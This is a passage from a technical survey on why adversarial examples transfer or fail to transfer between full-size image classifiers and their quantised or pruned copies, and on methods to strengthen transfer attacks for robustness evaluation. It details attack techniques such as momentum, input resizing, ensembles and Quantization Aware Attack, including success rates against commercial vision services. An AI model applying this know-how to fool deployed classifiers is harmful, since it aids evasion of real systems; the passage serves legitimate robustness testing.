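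## Finding out why a transferred example fails

When an adversarial example fools a full-size model but not its compressed copy, the copy's owner needs to know why. If the example barely fooled the full-size model, the attacker can alter the image slightly more and try again. If the copy is sensitive to quite different changes in the image, the attacker needs a better source model. Studies of compressed models offer four main explanations: rounding, misaligned gradients, clipping, and examples that barely cross the source model's decision boundary.

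### Rounding

Suppose an activation in a 2-bit network is 0.40 on the clean image and the attack raises it to 0.48. Under the DoReFa-Net rule both values round to 1/3, so the next layer receives the same number in both cases. If the attack raises the activation to 0.52, it rounds to 2/3, and a change of 0.12 grows to 0.33. Bernhard and colleagues call the first effect "quantisation value shift" and suggest it as one reason for poor transfer.

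Rounding the weights can also cancel an attack. For example, a unit might multiply two pixels by 0.40 and 0.30 and add the results. An attacker who raises the first pixel by $d$ and lowers the second by $d$ changes the sum by $0.10d$. With 2-bit weights, both multipliers round to 1/3, so the same change to the pixels leaves the sum unaltered.

Rounding removes some small changes and enlarges others, and on average it doesn't shrink them. If an activation is equally likely to lie anywhere between two levels a distance $s$ apart, a change of size $d < s$ moves it to the next level with probability $d/s$. The change then becomes $s$, so the average change after rounding is $(d/s) \times s = d$. At 2 bits, a change of 0.08 vanishes about three times in four and roughly quadruples the rest of the time. This can spoil or help an attack that relies on many small changes working together.

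Pixels are different because an unmodified image already sits exactly on the permitted levels, so rounding removes any change of less than half a level. This may explain a pattern that Costa and Pinto found when they gradually raised PGD's $L_\infty$ limit. On CIFAR-10 and the coffee-leaf photographs, the original model and its 16-bit copy lost accuracy smoothly and together, while the 8-bit copy lost it in sudden steps. PGD moves many pixels by the same amount, so rounding the images to 8 bits would make many of the changes appear at once when the limit passed half a level. Costa and Pinto attribute the steps to quantisation shift, but rounding the images could produce them even if the 8-bit copy behaved exactly like the original.

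Changes to an input can also grow as they pass through a network. Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, found that networks with at least 5 bits matched full-precision ones on clean images but lost significantly more accuracy under attack. This surprised them, since coarse rounding ought to remove small disturbances. They argue that each layer can amplify the change until it pushes activations to a different level, and rounding then enlarges it further. For example, if five layers each double a change of 0.01, it reaches 0.32, almost the full gap between 2-bit levels. Bernhard and colleagues note that this evidence is limited because Lin and colleagues used only FGSM, with full access to the model, against simple activation rounding.

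One way to measure this growth is the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify the difference between two inputs. *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks* (2020) applies it layer by layer to the errors that weight rounding introduces. A layer with a constant of 2 at most doubles an error, whether it comes from an attacker or from rounding.

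To see where a transferred example loses its effect, an evaluator can compare the target's internal values on the clean image $x$ and the adversarial one $x'$. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantization Aware Attack*, compute this feature divergence at each layer $k$:

$$\frac{\|f_k(x') - f_k(x)\|_2}{\|f_k(x)\|_2}$$

where $f_k$ is the output of layer $k$. They tested 2- to 5-bit versions of ResNet-34, a mid-sized image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Examples made on the full-precision network caused much less divergence than examples made directly on the quantised target. Yang and colleagues read this as rounding at work. However, a target whose gradient points elsewhere would also respond weakly to the transferred examples, with or without rounding.

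Another result from the same study suggests that rounding is not the main cause. Examples made on the full-precision ResNet-34 fooled the 8-bit version 99.2% of the time, the 5-bit version 78.8% and the 2-bit version 76.7%. Two-bit levels are far coarser than 5-bit ones, so if rounding were erasing the changes, the 2-bit rate should have been well below 78.8%. Bernhard and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 networks support the same conclusion, since at 2 and 4 bits, rounding the activations as well as the weights made almost no difference to transfer.

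None of these studies isolated the effect of activation rounding. A direct test would switch off activation rounding in the copy, leave its weights unchanged, and rerun the failed examples. If they now succeed and the copy's accuracy on clean images has hardly changed, activation rounding caused the failures.

### Misaligned gradients

Some examples fail because the source and target models are sensitive to different changes. Let $g_S$ and $g_T$ be the gradients of the source's and target's losses with respect to the image. For a small change $\delta$, the target's loss rises by about $g_T \cdot \delta$. The attacker knows only $g_S$, and takes a step of $L_2$ size $e$ along it, so $\delta = e\, g_S / \|g_S\|_2$. Substituting this gives

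$$L_T(x+\delta) - L_T(x) \approx e\,\frac{g_T \cdot g_S}{\|g_S\|_2} = e\,\|g_T\|_2 \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. With a target gradient of norm 2 and $e = 1$, a cosine of 0.9 raises the target's loss by 1.8, and a cosine of 0.1 raises it by only 0.2.

Rehman and Shafique measured these cosines for their brain-signal networks, on inputs that both models classify correctly. Between a full-precision network and a copy quantized to 8 bits after training, the cosine was 0.998 for EEGNet and 0.996 for ShallowConvNet, the other network in the study. Pruning half the weights lowered it to 0.921 and 0.901, while pruning 30% of EEGNet's weights left it at 0.990. Their transfer results were also slightly weaker for the half-pruned copies than for the 8-bit ones.

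PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component, so Rehman and Shafique also counted how often the signs agree. For EEGNet, they agreed 98.6% of the time with the 8-bit copy and 86.1% with the half-pruned one. If every component were equally large, 86.1% agreement would preserve only about 72% of a single step's effect (86.1% minus 13.9%). The attack kept more than 92% of its effect in both directions, probably because the signs disagree mostly where the gradient is small.

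The link between alignment and transfer is still only a correlation. The half-pruned copies had lower cosines than the 8-bit copies for all nine people in the study, but within a single compression method, models with better-aligned gradients did not consistently show better transfer. Rehman and Shafique therefore describe the cosine as a local probe of the mechanism, not causal proof.

Bernhard and colleagues report much lower cosines on CIFAR-10, describing them as "relatively close to 0" both between full-precision and quantised networks and between networks with different numbers of bits. The fully 1-bit network had the lowest values and the worst transfer. However, the networks were apparently trained separately, which could also explain the low values, and they had no second full-precision network for comparison.

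A cosine close to 0 can still be enough for an attack. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude, so a cosine of 0.1 is well above chance. If the loss is roughly linear, an attacker with a cosine of 0.1 needs ten times the distortion that would suffice with perfect alignment. On Costa and Pinto's CIFAR-10 model, DeepFool needed an average $L_2$ distortion of only 0.08. Ten times that is 0.8, which is well within the $L_2$ distortion of up to 1.74 allowed by a common $L_\infty$ limit for CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value.

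Costa and Pinto's gradient cosines are hard to reconcile with their transfer results. They measured a cosine of 0.00 between the original CIFAR-10 model and both its 16-bit and 8-bit copies, yet AutoAttack examples transferred almost completely to both. On the coffee-leaf data the cosine was 0.99, yet many DeepFool examples failed on the 8-bit copy. A cosine of 0.00 between a model and a nearly identical 16-bit copy is so unexpected that I would suspect the measurement first. Costa and Pinto had to convert the copies back to 32 bits to compute gradients, and gradients on confidently classified images can be smaller than the numerical error.

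Yang and colleagues come closest to an intervention. They fine-tuned a 2-bit ResNet-34 while switching its activation rounding on and off. Using this network as the source model instead of the ordinary full-precision one raised the average success rate of one attack from 58.2% to 79.1% against seven target models of other designs. Across a set of 16 targets, though, the average cosine rose only from 0.118 to 0.125. Because the fine-tuning also exposed the attack to rounding, and may have changed the network in other ways, we cannot tell from this experiment how much of the gain came from alignment.

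### Clipping

A fixed-point format clips more values when it reserves fewer bits for the whole-number part. Zhao and colleagues gave their 4-bit networks one such bit, 8-bit networks two, and more precise networks four. The 4-bit networks therefore clipped far more values than the others.

Clipping weights hides differences in how much each pixel matters. Suppose a unit in the full-size model has weights of 4 and 1.5 on two pixels, and the copy's format can't store weights above 1. Both weights become 1, so an attacker who has only the copy changes the two pixels equally, although the first matters much more to the full-size model. The cosine between the two models' gradients is 0.91, so in this case clipping weakens the transferred attack by misaligning the gradients.

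Clipping activations limits how far an attacker can push any one of them. If an attack on the full-size model raises an activation from 0.8 to 3, the same image raises it only to 1 in a copy that clips at 1. An example that depended on that one large activation will probably fail on the copy, and an attacker with access to the copy would have to spread the effect over several activations.

Zhao and colleagues think clipping explains most of the slight protection they saw at 4 bits, though they present the effect of clipping activations as a hypothesis. They point out that transfer hardly changed above 8 bits, where their formats differed only in the number of fractional bits. But their 4-bit networks also lost fractional bits, and coarse rounding set many small weights to zero, much as pruning does. About 90% of the weights in the 4-bit CifarNet were zero or negative.

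An evaluator can test for clipping by comparing how many activations hit the maximum on the failed examples and on the clean images. To check whether clipping caused the failures, the evaluator could add integer bits to the 4-bit format, keep its three fractional bits, and rerun the examples. None of the compression studies here reports this experiment.

### Examples that barely cross the boundary

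When an attack minimises distortion, the logit of the wrong class may end up only 0.1 above that of the correct class. If compression typically shifts the gap between two logits by 0.3, the compressed copy may well classify the example correctly. An example whose wrong-class logit leads by 3 on the source model would still fool the copy after the same shift.

The evaluator records how far the wrong class leads on the source model for each adversarial example, then runs clean images through both models to see how much their logit gaps differ. If most failures are examples with small leads, the copy has probably not gained any real resistance. The evaluator can also enlarge the change to each failed image in steps of 10%, staying within the distortion limit, until the copy misclassifies it. An example that fools the copy after a 10% increase was a near miss, while one that still fails after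 the change has doubled suggests that the copy is sensitive to something else.

Raising the confidence parameter in the Carlini and Wagner attack comes closest to a controlled test, because it changes the lead without changing either model. Bernhard and colleagues tried values of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, and found that the tuned attack generally transferred better than the others. They reported only the best result for each source model, so their figures don't show how quickly transfer improves as the lead grows. The exception was when the source was a fully 1-bit network, where the attack struggled to find confident errors without changes a person would notice.

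Costa and Pinto found further evidence that tiny changes are fragile when they tested adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples to make it more robust. On a task of detecting people in photographs, this raised the average $L_2$ distortion that DeepFool needed from 0.22 to as much as 2.88. Yet the 8-bit copies of the adversarially trained models did worse against transferred DeepFool examples than copies of models with other training-based defences. Costa and Pinto attribute this to rounding, which erased the tiny changes but not the larger ones. Retraining altered much else about the models, so the result does not separate the effect of rounding from that of the wrong class having only a small lead. It does show that a copy can resist DeepFool because the attack makes such small changes.

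### Why examples transfer at all

The four explanations concern what compression changes. Research on why two models share adversarial examples at all is more general, and much of it builds on the same first-order approximation.

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, looked at how many independent directions would work for an attacker. Suppose the attacker must raise the loss by $\gamma$ with a step of $L_2$ size $e$. Each direction that works must contain a component of the gradient of at least $\gamma/e$. For directions at right angles to each other, the squares of these components add up to at most $\|g\|_2^2$, so the number of such directions is at most

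$$\frac{e^2\,\|g\|_2^2}{\gamma^2}$$

With $e = 1$, a gradient of norm 2 and $\gamma = 0.5$, there can be up to 16 orthogonal adversarial directions. Tramèr and colleagues estimated that adversarial examples fill a continuous region with about 25 dimensions, and found that different models share a significant part of it. The more dimensions each model's region has, the more likely the regions are to overlap. On this account, an example in the overlap fools both the original and a compressed copy, even if their gradients differ.

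Tramèr and colleagues also altered a set of handwritten digits by adding a clue that a quadratic model could use and a linear model could not. Attacks could fool each model, but the adversarial examples did not transfer between them. Two accurate models can therefore both be easy to attack and still fail in different ways if they rely on different information. Because the experiment changed the data directly, it is good evidence that transfer isn't inevitable, though a compressed copy usually has much more in common with its original than these two models had with each other.

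Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that models share adversarial examples because they learn the same non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the class but that an attacker can alter with changes people barely notice. To test this, they slightly altered training images so that an existing network would assign them to another class, then relabelled them with that class, so the labels looked wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these images still classified ordinary test images much better than chance, so the alterations must have carried real information about the classes. If their explanation is right, a quantised or pruned copy that keeps the original's features will keep many of its weaknesses, and even a network trained from scratch on the same data will learn some of them.

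*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2019) identifies three quantities that affect transfer. Two appear in the first-order formula: the size of the target's gradient and its alignment with the source's. The third is how much the source model's loss varies when the model is trained on a different sample of data. An attack on a highly variable model may exploit a quirk that the target does not have. Demontis and colleagues varied how strongly training discouraged complicated solutions (regularisation) and found that examples made on simpler source models tended to transfer better.

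Zhao and colleagues suggest that pruning removes unimportant weights and smooths the model's decisions, so the gradient leads towards changes that also matter to the full-size model. This could explain why moderately pruned networks make good source models, but Zhao and colleagues did not test it separately.

The first-order formula is reliable only if the gradient stays about the same over the step. If the target's gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, the formula's error over a step of length $e$ is at most $\beta e^2/2$. For a gradient of norm 2, a cosine of 0.1 and a step of length 1, the formula predicts a rise in loss of 0.2. With $\beta = 0.1$ the true rise is between 0.15 and 0.25, but with $\beta = 4$ it could be as high as 2.2, which is more than the rise of 2 that the formula predicts for perfect alignment.

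Yang, Li and colleagues (*TRS*, 2021) proved upper and lower bounds on transfer that depend on gradient similarity and smoothness. They conclude that gradients at right angles do not guarantee low transfer unless the models are also smooth. To test this, they trained groups of models to have both properties, which reduced transfer among them. This caveat matters especially for quantised networks, because rounding makes the loss change in steps. A low cosine similarity between gradients computed with the straight-through estimator is therefore weak evidence of how a larger change to the image will affect the model.

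### Why a compressible network can be more fragile

Compressibility can also affect how easy a network is to attack directly. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) studied networks in which a few neurons, or a few directions in each layer's weight matrix, account for most of the layer's output. These networks are easy to compress because removing the other neurons or directions reduces accuracy only slightly. But a change to the image that lines up with one of the dominant directions grows much more than it would in an ordinary network.

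Suppose one layer stretches its input by a factor of 3 in each of two perpendicular directions, while a more compressible layer might stretch it by 4.2 in one direction and 0.6 in the other. These factors are the singular values of each layer's weight matrix. Their squares add up to 18 in both layers, so the weights have the same overall size by this measure. The second layer is easier to simplify because dropping the weak direction loses little, but an attacker who finds the strong direction gets 40% more amplification than with the first.

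Barsbey and colleagues expressed this as an upper bound. For a two-class network, the average loss under an attack of $L_2$ size $\epsilon$ exceeds the clean loss by at most $\epsilon L \|C\|_2$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of all the layers before the last and $C$ holds the last layer's weights. Concentrating a layer's weights in fewer directions raises their bound on $L$. A higher upper bound doesn't prove that a network is more fragile, so they tested the prediction experimentally.

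They trained a small network on handwritten digits and gradually increased a penalty that pushed its weights into fewer directions while holding their overall size fixed. As the penalty rose, accuracy under attack fell sharply. The adversarial changes lined up more closely with the dominant directions and shifted the network's internal values more, as the explanation predicts. Larger image classifiers, including transformers, showed the same loss of robustness, even with adversarial training.

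A further experiment helped separate the effects of compressibility from those of weight size. Increasing the overall size of the weights made a network easier to attack one image at a time. Making the network more compressible also made it vulnerable to universal perturbations, which is consistent with the network using the same few sensitive directions for every input.

These interventions support fragility under direct attack more strongly than they support any of the four explanations of failed transfer. They cover pruning and low-rank compression, which keeps only a matrix's strongest directions, but not quantisation. Most of the comparisons are between uncompressed networks that differ in how compressible they are. In a pruning test with adversarially trained networks, the more compressible network never did better than the unpruned ordinary one, but it kept much more of its accuracy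 under heavy pruning.

Barsbey and colleagues report that compressed models inherit the original's vulnerability. This would make sense if pruning removes the weak directions and keeps the dominant ones, because an example that exploits a dominant direction should then work on both versions. Barsbey and colleagues did not measure transfer, but this explanation is easy to test. If it is correct, examples that line up with the original's dominant directions should transfer to a pruned copy more often than other examples with the same distortion and the same lead on the source model.

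## Strengthening the transfer attack before trusting a failure

An attack can fit an example so closely to the source model that it fools no other model. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared more than a hundred attacks, mostly with ResNet50 as the source and a limit of 16/255 on the change to any pixel value. FGSM, which takes a single step, fooled ResNet50 on 49.2% of images and VGG-16, an older network, on 54.6%. BIM, run for ten steps, fooled ResNet50 on 99.6% but VGG-16 on only 36.5%.

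A poor choice of source model can hide a weakness completely. In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2023), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network that misclassified 22.2% of clean images. It misclassified 22.1% of the PGD examples made on an ordinary ResNet50, so the attack seemed to do nothing. When the source model was also adversarially trained, the network misclassified 62.0%.

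Making an adversarial example is a little like training a model. The attacker adjusts pixels instead of weights, and wants the result to fool a model that wasn't used to make it. Several methods that reduce overfitting in training therefore also improve transfer.

### Confidence and momentum

In the Carlini and Wagner attack, a higher confidence parameter $\kappa$ costs more distortion, and we can estimate how much. Suppose the correct class leads the wrong one by $m$ on the clean image, and this lead shrinks by $G$ per unit of $L_2$ distance. Reaching the boundary takes a distortion of $m/G$, and giving the wrong class a lead of $\kappa$ takes

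$$\frac{m + \kappa}{G}$$

With $m = 4$ and $G = 8$, raising $\kappa$ from 0 to 4 doubles the distortion from 0.5 to 1. Logit scales differ between networks, so it makes sense to choose $\kappa$ in proportion to the typical lead on clean images. The evaluator then raises $\kappa$ until too many examples exceed the distortion limit.

PGD and BIM have no $\kappa$, but they can build a margin by continuing to raise the loss after the prediction has changed. An implementation that stops at the first error loses this margin. In *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Petrov and Hospedales (2019) chose strong settings for FGSM, BIM and the Carlini and Wagner attack to correct what they saw as problems in earlier transfer tests.

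Momentum changes the direction of each step. Instead of following only the latest gradient, the attack keeps a running total:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(\theta, x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(\theta, x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\}$$

The total starts at zero, and $\mu$ sets how much the earlier gradients count. Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values stops one steep step from dominating the total. If a pixel's scaled gradients over three steps are 3, 2 and −1, BIM reverses direction at the third step. With $\mu = 1$ the total is still 4, so the momentum attack keeps moving the pixel in the same direction. The reversal may reflect a quirk of the source model at that point, which a target is less likely to share.

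Momentum needs no extra gradients. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues it raised BIM's success on VGG-16 from 36.5% to 57.9%. On ViT, a vision transformer, it raised success from 7.5% to 14.5%. (A vision transformer divides an image into patches and learns how they relate, while a convolutional network such as ResNet50 slides small filters across the image.)

Running the attack for longer doesn't necessarily help. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that momentum attacks converged within ten steps, after which transfer could get worse. Some variants compute the gradient at a point slightly ahead of the current image, in the direction of earlier gradients. These transferred best when they used only the most recent gradient to choose that point.

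A more compute-intensive approach calculates gradients at several points around the current image to find a region where the loss is high throughout. An example in such a region should still work if the decision boundary shifts slightly. The best method of this kind in Wang, Ge and colleagues' benchmark fooled VGG-16 on 95.3% of images and ViT on 68.4%.

### Random resizing and shifting

An attacker can also change the image at random before computing each gradient, replacing $\nabla_x J(\theta, x_t, y)$ with $\nabla_x J(\theta, T(x_t), y)$. In Diverse Inputs, $T$ resizes the image by a random amount and pads it to a fixed size. A pixel pattern that works only at one position and scale no longer raises the loss reliably, so the attack tends to find changes that still work after resizing. The attacker can average the gradients of several random copies at each step, but each extra copy adds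 another pass through the model.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that Diverse Inputs, a method from 2019, outperformed four other input methods when all five used the same number of copies. From a ResNet50 source, it fooled the convolutional network DenseNet121 on 99.0% of images, compared with 79.6% for PGD. Success on a vision transformer rose from 21.2% to 36.9%.

The evidence for shifting the image is mixed. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues rank it just behind resizing. In Wang, Ge and colleagues' benchmark, adding it to a momentum attack left success on VGG-16 at 57.9% and lowered it on MobileNet from 53.4% to 46.9%. Against DiffPure, a defence that tries to clean the image with a generative model, it raised success from 13.3% to 32.3%. Differences in implementation may explain some of the disagreement, since Wang, Ge and colleagues describe a shortcut that smooths the gradient instead of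 processing many shifted images.

Methods developed on large photographs can fail on small ones, and most of the compression studies used CIFAR-10, whose images are small. Yang and colleagues combined momentum with resizing, shifting and changes of pixel scale. From a ResNet-20 source on CIFAR-10, the combined attack fooled five other networks 45.3% of the time on average, compared with 57.2% for plain PGD and 62.9% for momentum alone. Running only the combined attack would therefore have underestimated transfer.

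### Several source models at once

An example that fools several models is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one. The simplest ensemble attack replaces the loss with a weighted average over $K$ source models:

$$J_{\mathrm{ens}}(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, J(\theta_k, x, y), \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1$$

The attacker can instead average the models' logits or probabilities and compute one loss from the result. Each step needs a gradient from every model.

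In Wang, Ge and colleagues' benchmark, a momentum attack using only ResNet50 as its source fooled four transformer-based networks 22.8% of the time on average. Adding three more convolutional networks as sources raised this to 54.4%. Their results hardly support their conclusion that adaptive weights work better than equal ones. Plain averaging scored 66.8% across all 13 targets, while four methods that adjust the weights or gradients scored 67.1%, 66.2%, 65.3% and 59.7%. The best ensemble method, at 74.1%, sampled many slightly different versions of its source.

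Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, combined convolutional networks with vision transformers after noticing that the two kinds of network rely on different parts of an image. When noise covered the regions most important to ResNet-18, the accuracy of other convolutional networks fell by up to 30%, but that of transformers fell by less than 10%.

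The NAMEA attack uses two small transformers and two convolutional networks as sources. It first computes gradients on the whole image, one source at a time. It then covers each source's important regions with noise, computes gradients on what remains, and merges the two sets of gradients. The second set is meant to capture features that the other kind of network uses.

With momentum, random resizing and a perturbation limit of 8/255, NAMEA fooled nine transformers 77.5% of the time on average and eight convolutional networks 83.7% of the time. Under the same conditions, the best rival reached 72.1% and 78.5%, and a plain ensemble reached 50.0% and 63.5%. Without momentum or resizing, NAMEA reached 46.7% and 51.0%, which is lower than the plain ensemble's rates with both techniques. An evaluator short of time should therefore add these two older techniques before trying a method as complicated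 as NAMEA.

### Randomly pruned copies of one source

Diversified Weight Pruning, from Wang, Wu and Chen (2022), in *Enhancing Targeted Attack Transferability via Diversified Weight Pruning*, makes extra source models out of the ones an attacker already has. It ranks each network's weights by magnitude and treats the smallest 70% as expendable. At every step of the attack it sets each expendable weight to zero with a probability of one half, so about 35% of the weights disappear, and the next step starts again from the full network. The pruned network is

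$$P(\theta) = (\mathbf{1} - \Pi \odot b) \odot \theta$$

where $\Pi$ is 1 for the expendable weights and 0 for the rest, and $b$ is a fresh string of random zeros and ones. The largest weights always survive, so the copies stay fairly accurate without retraining. The attacker computes no more gradients than before and stores no extra models.

Wang, Wu and Chen tested targeted attacks with 100 steps and a perturbation limit of 16 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. The baseline attack already combined momentum, resizing, shifting and scaling. They compared pruning with two other ways of varying the source models: Ghost Networks, which randomly drops activations and disturbs the connections that skip layers, and Dual-Stage Network Erosion, which adds further random scaling. The table gives the percentage of images that the target model assigned to the attacker's chosen class.

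| Target | Combined attack alone | With Ghost Networks | With Dual-Stage Network Erosion | With pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four convolutional networks, each attacked from the other three | 76.7 | 76.6 | 72.0 | 81.3 |
| Two adversarially trained networks | 34.7 | 40.7 | 42.1 | 52.2 |
| Seven networks without the usual convolutional design | 27.8 | 31.9 | 31.2 | 38.5 |
| Google Cloud Vision, 100 images | 27 | 43 | 42 | 50 |

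Wang, Wu and Chen emphasise gains of up to 10.1 points over the better of the two rival methods. Compared with the attack without any such method, pruning gained 17.5 points on the adversarially trained networks and 4.6 on the ordinary convolutional ones. Pruning helped more when added to shifting alone, where it raised the average on convolutional networks from 22.6% to 39.2%, than when added to resizing alone, where the average rose from 66.6% to 69.5%. Resizing seems to supply much of the same variety as pruning.

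Wang, Wu and Chen also compared the final adversarial perturbations for ten images, and found that those from differently pruned copies of one network were nearly at right angles. This may be consistent with the gradient cosines above 0.9 that Rehman and Shafique measured after pruning half the weights, because they compared single gradients, and small differences between gradients can accumulate over 100 steps.

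None of the target networks in these tests was compressed. Using pruned sources against a pruned phone model is an obvious next step, but we can't tell from the gains in the table how much it would help.

### A source that imitates several bit widths

The best source for attacking a quantised network may be another quantised network. About a fifth of the examples that Yang and colleagues made on the full-precision ResNet-34 failed on its 4- and 5-bit versions. Examples made on a 2-bit version fooled the 4-bit version 99.0% of the time and the 5-bit version 98.1%. The full-precision network was the better source for the 8-bit version, which the 2-bit examples fooled only 89.0% of the time. Someone who sees a fifth of their examples fail on a 5-bit copy can quantise the original further and make new examples on that version.

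A 2-bit source can also help when the target has a different design. It raised the success rate of attacks transferred from ResNet-34 to ResNet-18 from 85.7% to 93.5%, averaged over six precisions. The average also improved in the other direction, but success against the full-precision ResNet-34 fell from 83.3% to 80.8%.

Quantization Aware Attack builds on these results. Ideally, the source would learn to classify images at every bit width the target might use. Yang and colleagues found this too expensive and limited it to two:

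$$\min \sum_i \left[ L(f_{32}(x_i), y_i) + L(f_2(x_i), y_i) \right]$$

Combining even two precisions caused trouble, because networks with 2-bit and 32-bit weights produce very different internal values, and the same normalisation layers can't suit both. The method therefore keeps the weights at 2 bits and switches only the activations between the two precisions. Fine-tuning takes one pass over the training data. Both the fine-tuning and the attack alternate between rounded and unrounded activations. A version for networks quantised after training skips the fine-tuning and switches the rounding of both weights and activations on and off during the attack.

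Yang and colleagues added the method to six existing attacks on ImageNet, using ten steps and a perturbation limit of 16/255. With ResNet-34 as the source, average success rose by 4.6 to 20.9 points on seven ordinary networks and by 8.7 to 15.5 points on five adversarially trained ones. Plain momentum gained the most on the ordinary networks, but it still did worse than the combination of momentum, resizing, shifting and scaling, which reached 88.9% without the method and 93.5% with it. The version without fine-tuning, which they tested on VGG-16, gained 0.5 to 5.1 points on the ordinary networks.

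The gains on quantised CIFAR-10 targets were much larger. Yang and colleagues attacked 11 networks of 1 to 8 bits, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. With ResNet-20 as the source model, their method raised PGD's average success rate from 56.0% to 79.0%, while the best competing method reached 63.8%. With ResNet-56, the rate rose from 42.5% to 81.4%, and the best competing method reached 66.8%. The gains on quantised ImageNet targets are less clear, because the paper's abstract reports 2.6 to 31.1 points and its introduction reports 2.6 to 11.8.

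They also compared their source with simpler methods. It beat unmodified 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-bit sources against every target. It also beat ensembles of the 32-bit and 2-bit versions except on ResNet50, where one kind of ensemble did slightly better.

Wang, Ge and colleagues later retested the method in their own benchmark, using the method's specially trained source network. It fooled three convolutional networks 83.8% of the time on average, compared with 49.6% for the momentum attack from an ordinary ResNet50. On four transformer-based networks, the averages were 32.1% and 22.8%. Part of the difference may come from the change of source network, but the method seems to help most when the source and target are both convolutional.

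### Commercial services

Transfer attacks still fool commercial image-recognition services. Zou and colleagues sent 100 images per attack to each of three services and counted an attack as successful if the correct label was missing from the top five. NAMEA with momentum and resizing succeeded on 55% of images at Google, 53% at Alibaba and 64% at Baidu. The best competing attack succeeded on 52%, 48% and 61%. With 100 images, a 55% success rate has a margin of error of about plus or minus ten points, so these results don't show which attack is better.

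With twice the distortion limit, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues fooled Google Cloud Vision 55% of the time with PGD and 65% with random resizing. A neural network trained to generate adversarial changes reached 94%. The targeted attack of Wang, Wu and Chen made Google return a label close in meaning to the chosen class for 50% of images. The three studies used different limits and definitions of success, and Google may have changed its model between them, so we can't infer a trend from the figures.

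These rates don't apply to commercial vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in free text. Without a fixed list of labels to check, a test of these models needs its own definition of an error. Wang, Ge and colleagues' review describes attacks that exploit the numerical representation such models use for both images and text, but their benchmark covers only classifiers.

### Comparing attacks at equal cost

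Many published gains come partly from giving the new attack more computation than the attack it is compared with. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues report one such comparison, with Inception-v3 as the source and ResNet50 as the target. Variance Tuning, a 2021 attack that adds random noise to the image, had a success rate of 68.6% with 20 copies per step, against 65.4% for random resizing with one copy. When resizing also used 20 copies, its success rate rose to 76.5%.

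The table shows how much the number of gradients needed for ten steps varies. I counted one gradient for each model and each copy of the image.

| Attack | Gradients in ten steps | Other cost |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 10 | None |
| BIM with momentum | 10 | None |
| Random resizing, five copies | 50 | None |
| Plain ensemble of four models | 40 | Four trained models |
| NAMEA, as Zou and colleagues ran it | 320 | Four trained models, and a map of important regions for each gradient on a covered image |
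| Diversified Weight Pruning, one source | 10 | A new random mask at each step |
| Quantization Aware Attack | 10 | One pass of fine-tuning |

Attacks with the same $L_\infty$ limit can still distort images by different amounts. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that almost all transfer attacks changed images more visibly than PGD under the same limit, on five measures of image quality. A higher transfer rate may therefore be partly due to larger changes across the image.

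The choice of targets can also make an attack look stronger than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023) retested 12 methods on 18 models of four types, because earlier work had mostly tested transfer between convolutional networks. The ranking of the methods changed, and no single example fooled every model. Wang, Ge and colleagues add that newer published weights for the ResNet family are more robust than the old ones, so results on the old weights may overstate what an attack can do now. They also recommend saving examples as ordinary image files before testing them.

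Averages that include the source model favour attacks that nearly always fool it. Wang, Ge and colleagues include their source model, ResNet50, and report averages of 46.8% for Quantization Aware Attack and 46.5% for the Skip Gradient Method, which changes how gradients flow back through ResNet50. Without ResNet50, the averages are 44.3% and 42.1%.

### Deciding when to stop

An evaluator can stop adding attacks when new kinds fool the target on few images that earlier attacks missed. Suppose a full-size model and its 4-bit copy both classify the same 1,000 images correctly. BIM examples from the full-size model fool the copy on 420. Momentum fools it on 130 images that BIM missed, random resizing on another 90, and an ensemble of pruned and 2-bit versions on another 25. A second ensemble with different source models adds only 5, which raises the total success rate by half a percentage point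 to 67%.

The denominator here is all 1,000 images, because each attack fools the source model on a different subset. The 67% total applies to an attacker who can try several versions of each image. An attacker with one attempt is limited to the success rate of the best single attack. The evaluator should choose that attack using separate images.

For each attack, the evaluator should plot transfer success against the number of steps, as Zhao, Zhang and colleagues recommend. If the curve is still rising at the last step, the attack needs more steps. If it peaked earlier, testing only the final examples underestimates the attack. The evaluator should also use different kinds of attack, since five variants of momentum may all fail on the same images.

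If the total levels off at a low figure, a second full-size model, trained separately, again serves as a control. If the same attacks fool that model on 90% of images but the compressed copy on only 30%, the attacks work and the copy differs in some way that reduces transfer. If they fool each model on only 30% of images, there is no reason to credit the compression for the low figure.

Finally, a direct attack on the copy under the same distortion limit shows how many adversarial examples the transfer attacks may have missed. If it fools the copy on 980 of the 1,000 images, adversarial examples exist for at least 310 images on which the transfer attacks failed, and an attack using a better source model might find them.

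## Attacks that fool only one version, and defences that combine versions

An attacker sometimes wants an adversarial example not to transfer. If a firm checks suspicious images on its full-size model, an image that fools only the phone copy will pass the check. A defender can also use several versions together, refusing to answer when they disagree.

### Fooling the copy but not the original

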